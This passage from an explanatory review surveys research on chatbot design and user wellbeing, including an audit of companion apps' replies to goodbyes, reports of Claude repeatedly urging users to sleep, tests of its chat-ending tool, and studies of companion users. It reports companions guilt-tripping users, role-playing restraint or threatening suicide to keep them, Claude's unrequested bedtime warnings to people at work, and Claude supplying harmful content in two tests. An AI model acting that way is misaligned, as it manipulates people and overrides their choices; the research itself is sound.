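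| What the chatbot did | Rise in sense of ownership, five-point scale | Recalled significantly more of their text | Recognised their sentence significantly more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered only with questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Demanded prompts of at least 20 words and wrote about half as much back | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| Gave one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Hid its reply again after 15 seconds | 1.21 | Yes | No |
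| Asked for the user's own attempt before replying | 1.04 | No | No |
| Showed its reply only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 | Yes | No |

The increases are relative to the ordinary chatbot, whose users rated their sense of ownership at only 2.00 on average. All six versions also increased users' workload and the time they needed. The two that improved both kinds of memory never supplied a finished paragraph, so users had to put one together themselves. When people gave their own attempt first, the chatbot wrote a fuller version that they could simply adopt, which may be why they remembered it no better.

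People who wrote without any AI felt the strongest ownership, recalled the most, and finished sooner on average than people using any of the six. Their recall score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the questioning version and 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot. On these measures, writing without AI worked better than making the chatbot harder to use, though Chen and Gero didn't assess how good the paragraphs were.

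The version that demanded long prompts made its reply contingent on the user's effort, at least as measured by length. Some users faked the effort. One padded requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the model had written earlier. Compton and Nagendran worried that people might learn to please a contingent assistant instead of improving, and a few users did so here within minutes.

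Chen and Gero also tried designs that withheld a reply for a long time, inspired by Forest, an app in which a virtual tree has to finish growing before a session of focused work ends. They dropped these long lockouts because people chat in short, quick turns, so a long wait seemed out of proportion and likely to feel like a punishment. They wanted people to use the chatbot more thoughtfully, but accept that long delays may suit a product meant to discourage use.

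That exception matters for someone chatting late at night. When the friend goes home, the woman gets no help with her reasoning, but she does stop talking about the promotion. A lockout that works poorly as a writing aid could still get her to stop at two in the morning. Reactions to the version that hid its reply after 15 seconds hint at how people might respond. One participant gave up on it and said, "I just wrote it myself", while another thought its only use was to frustrate people. No one in the study had come to the chatbot for comfort, and someone who had might be much more upset by a lockout.

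### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps sometimes ask users to stay when they try to end a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each of the 1,200 replies was emotionally manipulative.

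In five of six companion apps, 37.4% of the replies to a user's goodbye were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which was the most common tactic. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

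The audit doesn't establish that the companies planned any of this. On some of the apps, users create the characters, and a possessive character might cling to someone because its creator wrote it that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions or from training. Companion apps can do without these tactics, as Flourish does. It focuses on wellbeing and is a public benefit corporation.

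The team then tested the tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye message, as instructed. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

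| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

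All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing had by far the largest effect. It raised the number of messages by more than 14 times the neutral figure, but that figure was so low that the rise was only between three and four messages. This reply worked by making people curious, and imitated neither hurt nor a limit. The display of need had the smallest effect, adding less than half a minute. Participants were paid and had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who need to leave.

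In the team's statistical analysis, curiosity accounted for much of the promise's effect. For all five replies, anger helped explain why people wrote more but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they sent a few sharp words and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect didn't depend on much of a relationship. Guilt might matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for a year, but none of these experiments could test that.

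Politeness probably also played a part, though the researchers didn't include it in that analysis. They read 250 of the conversations that had continued after the goodbye. In 75%, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user gave a courteous or softened reply. Of the people Jessie told "I need you", 54% responded politely, and some comforted it. One wrote, "You take care of yourself too". Others were less gentle, and one told Jessie that it was about to stop existing. Some people apparently show software the same courtesy that can keep them talking to another person.

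When the friend at dinner shows that she is tired, the conversation ends. The companion's display of need makes it harder to leave, because it makes the user responsible for the feelings of something that isn't known to have any. Both displays change what people do, as the iCat's scolding did. An imitated signal isn't justified just because it works, since the same technique can help someone save electricity or keep them up at night. Whether such displays are wrong depends on more than their effects.

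### What the pleas cost the companies

Companies would have a commercial reason to stop AI companions from clinging if it drove users away. In the experiment where people only read the exchange, the two replies that expressed neediness or role-played physical restraint raised the intention to quit the most. People were also more inclined to criticise the app to others after these replies, at 62 and 67 points compared with 35 for the neutral reply. More of them thought the company deserved to be sued, although the averages on that question stayed below 40.

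Participants rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but those who read it were no more likely to want to quit, complain or sue than those who read the neutral one. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation, though these ratings suggest that participants noticed it to some extent.

These ratings concern a single exchange with an invented app, and people who say they would quit often don't. But some participants reacted without being asked. After the main experiment, one posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy and possessive and compared it to former friends and partners. If paying customers feel the same way, companies may give up displays of hurt out of self-interest. They would have no such reason to give up the curiosity hook, which kept people chatting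 the longest and did the company no harm.

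## Records of deployed assistants: rest reminders, ended conversations and pushback

In those experiments, researchers arranged for the machines to show displeasure or need. Some assistants that people use every day have also begun to suggest rest, end conversations or disagree, and users, journalists and the companies have recorded what happened. These records cover far more people than a laboratory could, in conversations they chose to have. But the records have no control group, so they are better evidence of what an assistant did than of what effect it had.

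### Claude tells users to go to bed

In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that it kept telling them to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of people on Reddit had described this over several months. Some of the messages were a plain "get some rest", others were more personal, and Claude often repeated them. It told one user to go to bed "for the THIRD time tonight". Another user wrote that Claude often told them to rest at around 8:30 in the morning and promised to pick things up again in the morning. Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026) mentions a case at 10:47 a.m. and says Claude also urged people to drink water and take breaks.

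PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) traces the reminders back to at least March, in models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Some users found them thoughtful, but others resented them, including one who complained of "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" from a work tool. Users who told Claude to stop, or wrote an instruction into its settings, had mixed success.

Posts on Reddit can't show how common the reminders were or whether they helped. Someone who read one, agreed and went to bed had little reason to post about it. PCWorld's writer had never received one.

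Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. Nobody has confirmed the cause. Some users suspected a deliberate wellbeing feature, and others thought Anthropic wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely, because Claude had no information about how much a person had been using it and Anthropic had just arranged to buy much more computing capacity. McAllister's hope of fixing the behaviour is also evidence against a deliberate feature.

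Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggests that the model was repeating what people write in similar situations, because it was trained on countless books in which humans sleep at night. That would explain the wording, but not why Claude in particular became known for this, since other companies' chatbots are trained on much the same books.

Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research company, offered two other guesses. One is that Claude was influenced by its system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. Noqta also links the habit to a built-in instruction about wellbeing. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so outsiders can partly check this. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, picked out the main differences between the two prompts, and none concerns sleep. These changes couldn't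 have started the habit, because Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April and the reminders had begun by March. A general instruction to look after users could still have contributed.

Derikiants also guesses that the model starts to wrap up when a conversation nears its context limit. If so, the reminders should cluster at the end of very long conversations, but Noqta reports one after only a brief afternoon of coding.

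Training could also have made Claude too quick to show concern. Anthropic rewards its models for appropriate answers on sensitive topics, and judges appropriateness partly by people's feedback and partly by its own idea of Claude's character. A model that learned to show concern for distressed users might also show it to programmers who sound tired. This is another guess, but Anthropic could test most of these explanations by replaying the same conversations at different lengths, with different clock times and instructions, and counting the reminders.

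### Guessing that someone is tired

A friend who says "you look exhausted" has usually seen the other person's face, but a text chatbot has only the messages and whatever else the company supplies. In the 8:30 a.m. case, Claude evidently had the wrong time or none. A model that goes by the length of the conversation will often be wrong. Suppose it suggests sleep in every long conversation, but the user should be in bed in only one out of five. Because four out of five reminders are mistaken, users learn to skip them, including correct ones that arrive at two in the morning.

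Knowing the time would prevent the worst of these mistakes. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which gives the instructions published on 9 November, has a slot for the current date and time, though in a passage about events after the model's training. Even with the right time, Claude couldn't tell a nurse who has just got up for a night shift from someone who has been awake for twenty hours, unless they said so.

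The reminders also differ from what the friend did at dinner. She talked about her own limits when she mentioned her early shift, whereas Claude talked about the user's limits, which the user knows better than Claude does. This may be why some people found the reminders patronising. The friend also goes home after saying goodnight, while Claude keeps answering messages, as it did with the user it told three times to go to bed.

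It is unclear whether newer models still remind users to rest. The November system prompt for Opus 5 contains no instruction for or against mentioning sleep or breaks. It does include a rule, which Willison had noticed in the prompt for Opus 4.7, that Claude should let people go when they want to end a conversation. But if the reminders came from training, the system prompt wouldn't show whether they have stopped.

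### Break reminders that run on a timer

Software can measure how long someone has been chatting much more reliably than a language model can infer whether they are tired. In August 2025, OpenAI began using a pop-up to tell ChatGPT users in long sessions that they had been chatting for a while and ask if it was a good time for a break. Users could continue with one tap. Character.AI, a companion app, had announced the year before that it would notify users after an hour-long session, and some laws now require similar reminders.

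In July 2026, Anthropic added a more detailed version, the Reflect dashboard. Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, likens it to a mix of a phone's screen-time tool and Spotify Wrapped, the music service's yearly summary of a person's listening. The dashboard shows people what they typically ask and how their habits change over time, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic's Reflection Beta Tracks Your Claude Habits*. It can also remind them to log off and lets them decide what they want from a session before they start. Mitchell notes that the feature also helps Anthropic present Claude as the responsible choice in a crowded market.

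Within about two months, Anthropic had promised to get rid of one kind of reminder and had introduced another. The dashboard has a firmer basis because it uses a record of what the person did. A record of topics could also show the woman on how many evenings she had brought up the promotion, which a timer can't do.

OpenAI and Character.AI announced their reminders without any evidence that the reminders shorten sessions or improve wellbeing. Ordinary usage data couldn't provide that evidence and might even suggest that reminders lengthen sessions, because a reminder set for, say, 60 minutes appears only in sessions that last at least an hour. To test the effect, a company would need to switch reminders off for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves over several weeks. It should measure total use as well as session length, since people might take the break and then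 come back for longer.

Timers also treat compulsive and useful chats alike. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude's website. Conversations about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts or major financial decisions, averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences. If more turns mean more time, a reminder based on duration will often interrupt people during high-stakes tasks.

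### When Claude closes the chat

Some Claude models can also end a conversation in Anthropic's consumer chat products, as *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes. Typically, the user has kept making harmful requests or being abusive despite Claude's refusals. Claude may end the chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and it sees no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

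After Claude closes a chat, the user can't send any more messages in it. Their other conversations are unaffected, and they can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there. Either way, Claude responds as though it had never closed the chat.

Anthropic introduced the feature mainly for the model's sake. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considers letting it leave distressing conversations an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Whether closing a chat is an honest signal depends partly on what those observations mean.

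The announcement doesn't give a figure for how often Claude ends conversations, but predicts that the vast majority of users will never notice. For The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting.

Mehta (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*. He ran 96 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a simulated version of the tool, with instructions based on Anthropic's public description. The users were scripts of five to eight messages that continued no matter what Claude replied.

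| What the scripted user did | Conversations that Claude ended |
|---|---|
| Asked Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Kept asking for harmful content | 8 of 16 |
| Sent "what" or "ping" over and over | 2 of 8 |
| Was rude but stuck to a task | 2 of 12 |
| Insulted Claude more and more | 0 of 16 |
| Insisted that Claude existed to serve them | 0 of 12 |
| Pleaded with Claude not to leave them | 0 of 12 |
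| Was in serious distress | 0 of 8 |

Claude never ended a conversation because of insults alone, even though abuse is one of the feature's stated purposes. It also followed its instructions not to leave users in distress, but eight conversations are too few to rely on. If Claude left 30% of such users, the chance of seeing no case in eight would still be 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

Mehta compared these conversations with 112 in which Claude had no tool for leaving, and had another copy of the model rate them all without telling it which had the tool. The rater scored Claude with the tool about half a point more appeasing on a five-point scale towards people who insulted it or kept asking for harmful content. Mehta had expected the option to leave to make the model firmer. Across all the conversations, the difference was close to zero. In two of the harmful-request conversations, Claude supplied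 the information instead of leaving or refusing.

The woman with the lost promotion would almost never encounter this feature. The scripts closest to her situation are the pointless repetition, which has much less substance than a grievance, and the pleading, where Claude never ended the conversation. Mehta also mentions online complaints that Claude had ended conversations over ordinary disagreements, but stresses that they aren't representative.

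According to Mehta, Anthropic's welfare assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, recommends making the tool for ending conversations available wherever that model is deployed. In interviews for the assessment, the model said it wanted to be able to leave some interactions, but that in most cases it would rather try to help abusive users than leave. Anthropic also changed its rules for users in October 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* reports that the ban covers only sustained cruelty in extreme cases. A user who is kind to Claude can talk to it all night without breaking these rules.

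### Five turns with Bing

Microsoft had used a blunter method in February 2023, when it limited people to five turns per conversation with its new Bing chatbot and 50 turns per day. The chatbot had become hostile in some long conversations, and in one it told a journalist it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the model could no longer see the earlier conversation. Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60 within days, then several more times over the following months.

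Bing's limit applied to everyone and, like the message caps on today's services, did not depend on what people said. Claude closes very few chats, and whether it does so depends on how the user behaves. A person who has ignored several refusals can probably work out why the chat closed.

In both cases people could start a new conversation straight away, so a company would have to look at what they did next to find out whether the ending changed their behaviour. If most users opened a new chat and repeated the request, the ending was only an inconvenience. If they stopped for the night or asked for something else, it had some of the effect of a friend going home. Microsoft would have had an unusually good opportunity to study this, because each change in the limit moved the ending to a different point for a very large number of people at once.

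### How often Claude disagrees

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of conversations in which people came to Claude for emotional support, advice or company. An automated system picked out roughly 131,000 such conversations from about 4.5 million. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted advice on dangerous weight loss. Users tended to express themselves slightly more positively towards the end of a conversation, but the conversation logs don't record whether they still felt better the next day.

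Whether a rate below 10% is too low depends on how many users said something that deserved an objection. Claude would have objected to 8% of users if 8% deserved it and it objected to all of them, or if 40% deserved it and it objected to only a fifth of them. The logs don't show which happened because, unlike the Reddit conflicts that Cheng and colleagues used, they come with no verdict on who was in the wrong. The reasons for pushback are more informative than the rate, since a one-sided account of a lost promotion endangers nobody and so gives Claude little cause to object on safety grounds.

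Shao and colleagues looked at a wider range of conversations, held between 25 April and 9 May 2026, and found friction in 49.7% of them. They define friction as anything that slows the user's progress towards a goal, which is much broader than disapproval, and few of the cases they found resemble a frown. In 42% of the conversations with friction, both Claude and the user contributed to it, typically when Claude misread a vague request. In another 38.6%, the friction came from Claude, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted or made something up. Users caused the remaining 19.4%, nearly always by leaving out information.

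Refusals come closer to one, and some users pushed back against them by claiming the matter was urgent, appealing to Claude's sympathy or invoking some authority. A person may do the same when a friend disapproves, but the friend will remember it.

Shao and colleagues also classified friction as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning, and as unproductive if it led to confusion, delay or failure. About a third of topics, including software debugging and brand identity design, had both frequent friction and a high share of productive friction. These topics accounted for 40.8% of the tasks with serious consequences. The outcome also varied with how users responded to the problem. When they challenged Claude's reasoning, 81.5% of the conversations were productive, and when they corrected a factual error, 76.8% were. When users tried a new wording after Claude's service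 had removed an image, 40.4% of cases were unproductive.

These results fit the argument by Zohar and colleagues that some difficulty is good for people, at least in intellectual work, but they don't establish that the friction caused the benefit. People who can spot a flaw in Claude's reasoning probably already know more about the subject and would do better anyway. Also, in the most productive cases the user was correcting the assistant, whereas at dinner the woman was the one corrected, and she didn't welcome it.

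The study was an academic collaboration, but Anthropic supplied the data and ran the analysis with its own tool, Clio, which uses a language model to label each conversation. The researchers checked their labelling instructions on ten conversations for each feature. At first the model agreed with them 56% of the time, and they revised the instructions until it agreed on all ten. They tested the final instructions on the same conversations they had used to revise them, so the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on the other quarter of a million conversations.

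To protect privacy, Shao and colleagues saw only summaries of groups of conversations, so they couldn't follow what happened within a single one. They counted users as restarting in 0.8% of the conversations with friction, but this includes only people who started over within the same chat, not those who left and opened a new one. If the woman told Claude about the promotion in a fresh chat every night for a week, the data would contain seven conversations, and each could show no friction.

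## What users report: surveys, interviews and clinical cases

Company records stop when the user closes the chat. Researchers have surveyed users, interviewed them and read their online posts to learn about the rest of their lives, and psychiatrists have begun to describe patients. Many of these people have used a chatbot for months or years, far longer than any trial has lasted. But they chose whether to use one and how much, so it is hard to separate the effects of chatbots from the reasons people turned to them.

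### Character.AI users and their well-being

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Participants rated six statements about things like how satisfied, lonely and supported they felt, and 237 donated their chat histories.

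Only 11.8% of the users surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, and a person can write a love scene without feeling close to the character.

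People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48). β is the difference in well-being associated with one factor when the statistical model holds others, such as age and relationship status, constant. Intensive use, where chatbots were a frequent and valued part of someone's day, was associated with higher well-being (β = 0.27).

The effect of intensity differed between the two groups. Among people who came for entertainment, help or curiosity, one step up in intensity went with 0.30 more well-being. For those who came for companionship, the model subtracts 0.31:

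0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Heavy use therefore made practically no difference to how companionship users felt. The same sum for willingness to confide is 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so companionship users who confided more felt worse, although confiding in people usually goes with feeling better. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers used people's descriptions of their chatbots to identify companionship users.

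Of the conversations in which people confided most, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. This may partly explain why people who confided more felt worse, since someone in a crisis has more to confide and feels worse whatever the chatbot replies. A friend who heard the same things might look alarmed or call the next morning, but the survey can't show whether the lack of such a reaction did any harm.

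People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues did not find that isolation was linked to a smaller loss of well-being among these companionship users than among other users, as would be expected if chatbots made up for a lack of friends.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with small social networks was associated with poor well-being. The study's figures don't suggest that heavy use was especially harmful for this group. Isolated people had lower well-being overall, but the positive link between intensive use and well-being was strongest among those with the fewest close contacts. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, told Stanford HAI that many people feel lonelier when they engage with AI, but a one-time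 survey can't show that anyone became lonelier.

### A year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about twelve months apart. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of these had stopped using chatbots.

The researchers propose a chain of causes. People who engage heavily with a companion tend to keep doing so, the companion takes up time they would have spent with other people, and the loss of that time lowers their well-being. To estimate the last two links, the researchers multiplied them. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive (a common measure of how far scores spread) spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation more time with others went with about 0.14 higher well-being:

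−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Zhang and colleagues conclude that heavy users felt worse mainly because of reduced contact. But the difference in well-being they attribute to reduced contact is a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice in their own mood. After they allowed for contact, a link of −0.06 between use and well-being remained. It wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show there is no link. Taking both estimates at face value, reduced contact accounts for less than a third of the total link.

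The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the questions on current chatbot use and well-being. The results would look the same if people had moved to a new town, lost touch with friends and then talked to a companion more. The analysis allowed for well-being at the start, so the results don't just show that unhappy people stayed unhappy. But chatbot use at the start had no direct link to well-being a year later.

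Only 37% of participants returned, largely because nearly 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the site through which the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had initially used chatbots less intensively and reported lower well-being than those who didn't.

Such losses can create an apparent link where none exists. Suppose that companions have no effect, and that after a year half of the heavy users and half of the light users are doing well. If 20% of the heavy users who are doing well answer the second survey, and 40% of everyone else does, then out of 100 heavy users, 10 who are doing well and 20 who aren't will reply. Only a third of the heavy users who reply are doing well, compared with half of the light users, so the companions look harmful. If the heavy users who were doing worst had dropped out instead, the survey could miss a real harm.

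Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this. They used the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, then added a term based on that chance to their models. This helps with differences that the first survey recorded, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't reliably correct for what happened afterwards, such as a new partner or a lost job.

### Replika users before and after

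*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, used what people wrote at the time instead of relying on their memories. It compared the posts of Reddit users who had mentioned "my Replika" from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* puts their number at nearly 2,000. The comparison groups were similar Reddit users who discussed assistants such as ChatGPT, discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, or didn't post about AI at all.

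The method compares the change in Replika users' posts with the change in similar people's posts. If, for example, the share of lonely-sounding posts rose from 2% to 5% among Replika users and from 2% to 3% among similar people, the estimated effect would be (5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 percentage points. By this method, Replika users came to write more about relationships and grief, but also expressed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

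The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without Replika. The team's interviews with 18 users of AI companions cast doubt on this, because participants had often turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. If a man downloads Replika the week after his wife's funeral, his posts will probably become sadder with or without it, and matching him to someone with similar earlier posts can't account for the effect of her death.

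Some of the grief may also have been about Replika itself. The researchers identified users from posts written since January 2023, and in February 2023 the company removed erotic role-play from the app. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the grief, anger and sense of loss that followed.

In the interviews, people said that Replika and similar companions validated them and let them rehearse difficult conversations, such as with a supervisor at work. Some also withdrew from other people. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks that unfailing support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". This fits the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people who had used a sycophantic assistant expected dealing with a friend to take more effort.

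### Companions that say they need their users

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had begun a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Some participants used companion apps such as Replika or Kindroid, and others used ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

Many of the companions claimed to need care. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a student wrote to his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked why it was worried.

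Companions also ended their replies with questions, even when a conversation had reached a natural end. After one man said talking had made him feel better, his companion asked him to describe the feeling and added, "I've got all the time for you."

Some AI companions imitated disapproval or withdrew. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. A human partner who refuses to speak may also be manipulative, but in her case arguing quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more.

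Another woman's AI companion told her to change her dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. A user had based this character on a mentally ill figure in a book, so the threat may have come from the role the AI was given.

Chen and Hiniker nevertheless call it a relationship-based deceptive pattern, their term for features that serve the product by exploiting people's urge to build and maintain relationships. The interviews are good evidence of what users went through, but weaker evidence of what developers intended. The participants also chose which chats to share, and a few had already posted publicly about their relationships, so the audit of farewells by De Freitas and his colleagues gives a better idea of how often companion apps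 press users to stay.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studies teenagers, the group of most concern in the theories, through 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. A language model judged the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of parents, teachers and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model had marked as relevant to teenagers were marked correctly, but it missed a quarter of the posts it should have marked.

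One writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which they knew wasn't real. Others gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and one kept using the chatbot instead of studying for exams. Another found that real people now struggled to meet their expectations, because the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted. These accounts closely match the predictions about displacement and rising expectations. But the researchers searched for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts can't show how many teenagers have such problems.

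### Users who are glad that nobody judges them

The same Reddit posts also describe benefits that depend on these signals being absent. One writer tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another found it easier to convey panic through a role-play scene than to explain it to someone directly. A third rehearsed romantic conversations and gained the confidence to confess their feelings to a crush.

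Clinical psychologists would worry that rehearsing with a chatbot can serve as a safety behaviour, since avoiding judgement can prolong the fear of it. The teenager with the crush practised safely with the chatbot but then risked real rejection. The outcome could have been different for someone who enjoyed the rehearsal enough to stay with it.

Adults also value the absence of judgement. Vivian Ta and colleagues examined 1,854 public reviews of Replika and written answers from 66 users, according to Silicon Canals. People said the app gave them companionship and let them discuss things without fear of judgement or retaliation. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports similar findings by Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues, who read nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health. Several posters thought the app was better than their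 friends because it listened and didn't judge. People who had a bad experience and deleted the app early are probably missing from much of this evidence.

Some people seem to use AI to avoid depending on others. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026), students with an avoidant attachment style, who tend to be uncomfortable with closeness, used AI to protect themselves from feeling vulnerable, while securely attached students used it alongside the support they already had. Students were willing to tell AI personal things even though they recognised its limits as a partner.

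Autistic users appear in several of these studies. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks heard from dozens of its users. Many said they had experienced loss or isolation, were introverted, or identified as autistic. They described the companion as a more satisfying friend than any they had met in real life. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 20-year-old autistic man, felt that his family didn't understand his autism. His companion replied that its family had seemed to hate that it was autistic, too. He felt understood and thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health.

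His companion had no family, so the comfort depended on something made up. He had also wanted to leave the app but had been unable to stay away. Still, his case weakens the argument that people need social signals to learn. Someone who often can't tell why others have gone quiet is hurt by the silence without learning what caused it. They could learn more from a chatbot that explains in plain words how a remark might sound than from a frown.

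A handful of self-selected participants can't establish that autistic or socially anxious people benefit overall. Researchers could offer some of them, chosen at random, a chatbot for practice and then count how often each group started conversations with people. Freedom from judgement can also keep people using a chatbot even when they want to stop. PsyPost describes research on compulsive users in which the privacy of sexual role-play reinforced the habit by shielding them from judgement. One user with no romantic options in real life used the chatbot to make up stories and daydream. The psychologist Rose Guingrich points out in the Scientific American article that researchers also need to ask what alternatives heavy users have.

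### Where users' accounts and the trials differ

Users and trial participants largely agree that chatbots make them feel understood, but the evidence on harm is less consistent. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, using Replika for three weeks had no significant effect on loneliness, and the sycophantic assistant tested by Ibrahim and colleagues didn't reduce the time people spent with others. But the surveys and interviews describe users who feel worse and see less of other people.

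Harm could take longer than three weeks to appear. Companions may also mainly attract people whose social lives are already shrinking, in which case a trial that assigns companions at random should find little effect. Or the harm could be limited to some users, which an average across all participants could hide. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which, for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people.

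The evidence on guilt also conflicts. In De Freitas's experiments, guilt didn't explain why people kept chatting after a companion begged them to stay. Yet teenagers on Reddit wrote about guilt, and Laestadius found Replika users who felt guilty that they couldn't give the app the attention they thought it wanted. People who have confided in a companion for months can better describe that feeling than participants in a short experiment, but they may still misjudge how much it affects their behavior.

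### Asking again for reassurance

Reassurance seeking means repeatedly asking for confirmation that one is right, safe or liked after others have already given it. The woman who lost the promotion comes close to this if she asks her friend for the fifth time whether the decision was unfair.

In 1976, the psychologist James Coyne described how a depressed person's requests for comfort can wear out the people who answer them. The depressed person receives comfort but suspects that the helper is only being kind, so they ask again. The helper grows irritated but hides it behind more kind words, which now sound less sincere and give the person a better reason to doubt them. In one of Coyne's experiments, students who had talked to depressed patients by telephone felt more depressed and hostile afterwards, and more inclined to reject the other person, than students who had talked to people who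 weren't depressed.

Thomas Joiner and his colleagues later found that roommates were more likely to reject mildly depressed students who had low self-esteem and often sought reassurance, but only among men. In such cases the listener's fatigue limits the requests, but it doesn't help the person asking, because rejection confirms what he feared.

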